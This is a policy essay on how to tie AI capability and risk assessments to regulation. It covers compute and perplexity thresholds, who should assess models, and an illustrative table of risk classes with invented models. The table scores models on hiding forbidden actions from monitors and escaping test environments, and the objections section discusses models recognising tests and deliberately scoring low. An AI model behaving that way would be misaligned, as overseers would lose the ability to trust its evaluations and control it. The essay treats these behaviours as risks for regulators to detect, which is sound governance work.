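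The date of the companies' first contact with the government is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the lag. It was evidently short enough for an agency to issue advice before the findings became widely known. This was possible because the NSA was already responsible for the networks at risk, specialists could check the mathematics, and replacement standards were ready. Officials didn't have to settle how dangerous AI is in general before telling network operators what to do. The advice is still not a binding decision, because the agency urged operators to move faster but, as far as is known, did not order them to.

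On 30 November Anthropic made a separate discovery public in four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the newer standards. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the US standards, though it expected the attack to improve. Three days after publication, the US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. In this case outsiders could examine the evidence and judge the official response.

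Secrecy was easier to justify for the weaknesses in algorithms now in use, because publishing the details could have helped attackers before operators had time to switch. But secrecy left everyone else dependent on the companies and the governments they chose to tell. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States, and a government that was not told privately might have had to wait for the public statement.

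The informal channel also has no settled rules about what officials can ask for in return. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

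## Designing a link for AI capability and risk assessments

The cryptography findings reached officials quickly because two companies chose to report them and an agency already knew what to advise. Officials can't count on that for every dangerous ability. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development before long. He warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that if nobody has worked out the mechanism by then, politicians will adopt a flawed one. Designing the link between assessments and decisions means deciding what to measure, who measures it, what a result triggers, what applies in the meantime, how the rules change and how to check the results.

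### What to measure

GESAMP can score a chemical by the concentration that kills half the test organisms. AI has no equally simple measure of danger, so lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is becoming a poor guide. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and says a 10^26 threshold on its own left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which the EU already uses.

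David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his concern that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. McCandlish's figures, published a few days later, weaken the first objection, since many capable models evidently use amounts of compute much closer to the proposed threshold. The concern about cost remains, and how serious it is depends on what developers must do when a model crosses the threshold.

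OpenAI has proposed a different number. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word, or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next:

*loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the actual next word)*

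*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have one of 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be,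 who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but found serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests:

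| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. The gains came from training done after developers measure loss. Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe.

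OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a cap might slow progress more now than it would have then. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at their frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that it would.

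Comparing companies is even harder, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that even on the same data, a more accurate model can have a worse score. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and always assigns 80% probability to its chosen answer. Another gets 85 right but always assigns 99%. The first has a perplexity of about 1.65 and the second about 2.01, where lower is better, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

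These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but it is still useful. Kaplan accepts that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability, though no maximum. A low loss is therefore enough reason to test a model thoroughly, but regulators shouldn't exempt a model because its loss is high. Training computation can serve a similar purpose. Both measures are easy to obtain, so regulators could use them to decide which models need testing, and base the duties on what the tests find.

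Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second measurement is close to what OpenAI wants for its first limit, so the companies disagree more about how to measure danger than about what is dangerous. Neither company is neutral, and each may prefer a measure that suits its own models. But Kaplan could find the weakness in the proposal because he knew the field and had OpenAI's data. Rival firms on the ozone technology panel checked one another's claims in much the same way.

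### Who tests the models and judges the results

AI assessors can't rely on published studies as IARC does, because they need access to unreleased models, which only the developers have. GESAMP's process, in which companies supply the data and independent experts assign the scores, fits better.

Two competent laboratories should get similar toxicity results for the same chemical, but two teams testing the same AI model may get different scores, because the scores depend on which tools they give the model, how long they let it work and how skilfully they instruct it. A company that wanted a low score could put less effort into the test. The assessors should therefore run the decisive tests themselves, and the highest score that any qualified team can reproduce should count as the result.

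Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies, where they could check measurements on models that nobody else can see. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) also relies on outside auditors with extensive internal access. Auditors who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do. To limit this, a regulator could choose the auditors, move them between companies and pay them from a common fund.

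Most proposals for international bodies have a different purpose, which is to reach a shared view of the science. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue from the example of climate policy that countries need such a view before they can act together. They expect reaching one to be harder for AI, because its effects are harder to measure and predict and more entangled with national strategy. They thought the British-led report that became the *International AI Safety Report* had achieved a lot quickly, but with a narrow scope and a limited set of participants. The UN's newer panel has a wider mandate but too little access to score individual models.

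In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that summarising evidence and forming a consensus are separate tasks, and that nobody was doing the second. He would leave the summarising to the international report, since that work already takes more than a hundred people many months, and he considers the AI summits too political for scientists to reach a consensus there. He proposes using NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He acknowledges that it depends heavily on industry money but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. A yearly conference could hardly assess each model, but it might settle which test methods to trust.

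Some UN arrangements also come closer to a trigger. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes how UN analysts rate countries' food insecurity on a five-level scale, where crossing a level can set off intervention. In other fields, such as epidemics and nuclear safety, national bodies assess themselves and report to the UN. This costs the UN less, but the quality varies and reports can arrive late. For AI, national institutes could run the tests if an international panel compared their methods.

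### What a result triggers

An automatic duty works better with repeatable scores like GESAMP's than with contested judgements like IARC's on glyphosate. A ceiling on AI risk would also depend on a contested judgement. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring a company to cause less than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. They consider such a system the best in theory, since a company could earn more freedom by making its models safer. But they admit that judging risk is subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Companies would also have a strong incentive to attack the assessors who produced the risk estimate.

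The scheme below is an illustration, with invented scores, deadlines and models. A group of governments agrees to score models on what testers can observe in three areas. Testers first remove each model's safeguards to find out what it could do if someone got round them.

| Score | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Novices do no better with the model than with a search engine | Breaks into practice networks only through known flaws | Monitors catch nearly all forbidden actions |
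| 1 | Novices complete some difficult steps, using harmless substitutes | Breaks into well-defended practice networks with expert help | Hides some forbidden actions |
| 2 | Novices complete every step tested | Breaks into them without help | Hides most forbidden actions, or leaves the test environment |

A second table turns the scores into duties. When more than one rule fits, the strictest applies. An untested area counts as a 2.

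| Rule | Scores | Class | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 for escaping control, or 2 in both other areas | A | Keep the model in a sealed test facility, with no release and no use by other staff |
| 2 | 2 for biological weapons or cyberattack | B | Release only through the developer's servers, to customers it has identified, with safeguards that outside testers failed to break |
| 3 | 1 in any area | C | Release only through the developer's servers, monitor use and report incidents within 72 hours |
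| 4 | 0 in every area | D | Register the model, then release it in any form, including as a download |

Like the MARPOL table, this table scores hazard and then limits exposure. Treating untested areas as dangerous gives the developer a reason to test them. The ability to escape control is enough on its own to put a model in class A, because the usual safeguards work only if people can see what the model is doing.

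The governments also need to decide which models require a class, so that student projects, for example, don't need one. This scheme requires a class for any model that was trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that scores as high on a standard capability index as a model already in class A, B or C. The second condition covers models that reach that level with less training compute. To answer Sacks's objection, the governments charge fees in proportion to a developer's revenue, and a small company pays almost nothing for the first assessment.

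Other proposals attach different consequences to a result. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work that they publish. The government would adjust these shares as measured capabilities rise. This rule would slow progress overall, whereas the illustrated table applies to particular models. A government could use both, but it would have to define which work counts as safety. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that still works when companies relabel their work and that reasonable experts would apply similarly. The illustrated table should meet both standards.

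### What applies before there is a result

The shipping rules on unassessed chemicals support a strict default. In the illustration, every model that needs a class starts under the class A duties. The rule covers use by the developer's own staff because the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing.

A complete ban until the experts finish would be hard to defend when a new model may be obsolete within months. The scheme therefore borrows the provisional permit from MARPOL, with three changes:

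1. The developer submits its own test results and gives the assessors access to the model. Within 14 days, an outside tester checks the file and repeats a few tests.
2. The model then gets a provisional class, one step stricter than the developer's scores suggest. A model that appears to belong in class C operates under class B duties.
3. The provisional class expires after 60 days and nobody can renew it. The full assessment is due 45 days after the file is complete. If the assessors are late, the expiry date moves by the length of their delay, so that the company doesn't pay for it.

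The stricter provisional class guards against the lenient provisional assessments that the shipping rule allows. It also gives a company with a fairly safe model a reason to finish the assessment.

However, the provisional permit can't cover everything that a tripartite agreement covers. Ships stop carrying a chemical when the agreement on it expires, but copies of a model published for download stay on other people's computers whatever the regulator decides. So no provisional class in this scheme allows downloads. A model whose scores are all 0 gets class C at first and has to wait for class D.

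Some proposals would add a waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for this work. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of a set number of days, and that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. A fixed wait is easy to check and requires no score. But it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and a short wait does little good unless somebody uses the time to test the model.

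### Changing the table

Tests of AI become outdated faster than tests of chemicals. One benchmark asks models to reproduce the results of published papers. According to an Anthropic text reposted by the Chinese site 53AI, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The same text reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the evaluation group METR could measure without new tasks. If every new model gets full marks, the test can no longer distinguish a 1 from a 2.

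Scores can also be too close to distinguish one model from another. Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that Anthropic and OpenAI released rival models in the same week of February 2026, and that their scores on the main benchmarks barely differed. People found out how the models differed by using them for long tasks. Assessors need to be able to replace a test at short notice, and they need someone to decide the legal effect of the new scores, as IMO's members did when GESAMP began describing chemicals in more detail.

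In the illustration, the experts propose a change and the governments have 30 days to object. Unless a third of them object, the change takes effect 14 days after that period ends. This form of tacit acceptance takes 44 days, compared with nearly 17 months for the fastest of the three shipping changes. Shipowners needed that time to alter their ships. An AI developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers within days, but building a new safeguard may take months, so a change that required one would need to take effect later.

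In an emergency, two-thirds of the experts can make a rule stricter with three days' notice. The change lapses after 90 days unless the governments adopt it in the ordinary way. Some people would object, as Monsanto did to IARC's role in California, that unelected experts shouldn't make law. The time limit partly answers this objection, because governments decide whether the change lasts. The experts can't use the emergency procedure to loosen a rule, because that would give a company under commercial pressure a reason to lobby them.

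### Two invented models

Alder is a general assistant trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Birch is a programming agent trained with only 4 × 10^24 operations, but it needs a class too because it matches a class B model on the capability index.

Alder's developer submits a complete file on day 0, with scores of 1 for biological weapons, 1 for cyberattack and 0 for escaping control. Under rule 3, these scores would put Alder in class C. The outside tester finds nothing wrong, and on day 14 Alder goes on sale under class B duties. The assessors confirm the scores on day 45, so Alder moves to class C and the developer no longer has to identify every customer.

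Birch's developer reports 0 for biological weapons and 2 for cyberattack, but has not tested whether Birch can escape control. The missing score counts as a 2, which puts Birch in class A. The developer runs the missing tests and completes the file on day 20 with a score of 1. Rule 2 now gives class B, so the provisional class is still A. On day 65 the assessors confirm the scores, and Birch goes on sale with class B safeguards.

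| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| File complete | Day 0 | Day 20 |
| Provisional class | B, from day 14 | A, from day 34 |
| Final class | C, from day 45 | B, from day 65 |
| On sale | Day 14 | Day 65 |

The developers' own tests were accurate in both cases, but the more dangerous model waited 51 days longer. Birch would have reached the market without any assessment if the threshold of 10^25 operations had been the only condition.

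### Release pace and annual reports

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, or about one every 12 days. If each took 45 days to assess, nearly four of Google's models would be under assessment at any time. Six companies releasing at that rate would keep about 22 assessments open at once. With ten people on each, the assessors would need 220 staff, about six times as many as the European Commission's evaluation unit had when enforcement began.

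Autumn 2026 was probably busier than usual, and many releases are variants of a model that assessors already know. An AI regulator could borrow from IMO's shared approvals for ballast water systems and let a variant keep its parent's class if it scores no higher on a short set of tests than the last version that had a full assessment. If the tests compared it only with the previous variant, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without a full assessment.

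An annual report can't keep assessments of AI capability and risk current. The Hugging Face break-in, Google's four models and the cryptographic weaknesses all came in the months after the UN panel's preliminary report. So did three models that Anthropic uses internally, dating from August, September and November, which became public only because Kaplan included them in his charts. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An expert who relied on released models would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models already were.

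Writing time makes the gap longer. If authors stop accepting new evidence four months before publication, their newest evidence is 16 months old when the next year's report replaces theirs. Models took less time than that to go from 20% to the top of the scale on the paper-reproduction test. The research group Epoch AI equates a typical year's improvement at the frontier with the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

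An annual report is better suited to deciding whether the table has the right columns. If experts found that AI was doing more harm through fraud than through cyberattack, they could propose fraud as a fourth area. An AI body could also issue updates and warnings between full reports, as the ozone panels do.

### Checking the scores afterwards

Scientists detected unreported CFC-11 emissions by measuring the atmosphere, which they could do without any factory's permission. An AI model that hasn't left the company leaves no such trace, and this is perhaps the biggest weakness in the comparison with ozone. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests once a model is released, but until then the only independent evidence is what auditors see on the company's systems.

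The rules should therefore specify what happens when the evidence conflicts. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have failed to settle this for HFC-23. In the illustration, if an incident or an outside test shows an ability that the official score rules out, the model moves that same day to the class the new evidence supports. The assessors then have 14 days to confirm or reverse the change. The rule applies equally to cheating and honest mistakes, so nobody has to accuse the developer of cheating.

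Regulators should also check the table. If class D models caused as many serious incidents per user as class B models, the scores would be measuring the wrong abilities, even if assessors had assigned them carefully.

### Objections

Some models appear to recognise tests, so a low score may mean only that the model held back. Assessors can make the tests look more like ordinary work, and compare a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in use. They can also train it briefly on the dangerous task. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had most of the ability already. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. In the illustrated scheme, a model would score 2 for escaping control if there were good evidence that it behaves differently when it detects a test, because monitors can't rely on what they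 see.

A second difficulty is that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and they may go on disagreeing for years. The illustrated table doesn't require them to agree, because it is based on whether a model did something in a test, but governments still have to decide how much that matters. An AI table could start with rough thresholds, as the Montreal Protocol did, provided that the procedure for changing them works. Contested subjects, such as the long-term effects of AI on employment, belong in a report that governments must discuss but that doesn't automatically oblige them to act.

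Companies hold the evidence, and a strict default gives them a reason to share it only if they want to sell the model. A company that planned to keep its best model for internal research would gain nothing from an assessment. The ban on staff use is meant to close this gap, but a regulator could enforce the ban only if it knew the model existed. Auditors with access to records of computing use might notice a large training run, but a small one would be harder to spot, and McCandlish's figures suggest that small runs matter more than people thought.

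Those figures are also bad news for agreements between rival states. Many proposals rely on counting chips and watching large data centres, which no country could easily hide. After reading Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored computing may soon be enough for a dangerous model, if it isn't already. A reply there points out that McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more computing. If so, monitoring would still catch the leading models for now, but each improvement in efficiency would let more models go undetected.

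States that join such a scheme could require a class for any model sold in their markets, wherever its developer trained it. This kind of trade pressure, which the Montreal Protocol also used, would work less well for AI because a downloadable model can cross a border unnoticed, while a tanker has to enter a port. Lifland and colleagues argue that a country could still benefit from acting alone, since slowing American companies would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to learn from and less to steal. That argument is weaker if Chinese developers can make the same advances without American models.

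Assessors can't be as open about AI as GESAMP is about chemicals, because publishing a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and publishing any test lets developers train their models to pass it. Assessors could publish the scores and classes but keep the test questions private, and let specialists from several governments examine the questions. A small developer that disputed its score would then have to trust people who could not show it all the evidence, so the scheme would need an appeal body that could see all of it.

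Finally, the tests will sometimes block a useful model by mistake, and if dangerous models are rare, most of the blocked models could be harmless. Suppose 2 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of these but also flag 10% of the others. They would flag about 12 models, 10 of them harmless. Westover and Sheffield prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but in their proposal a false alarm only makes a harmless activity count towards a limit on computing. Here, a false alarm could keep people from using a model they need to find software flaws or design medicines.

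The best protection against false alarms is to make them short and reversible. A second team could retest any model placed in class A, and hospitals or security researchers could apply for supervised access during the retest. A company that loses two months to a false alarm has a legitimate complaint, especially if a rival releases five models during that time. Governments would have to weigh that harm against the risk of letting a company release a dangerous model for download, which nobody could undo.
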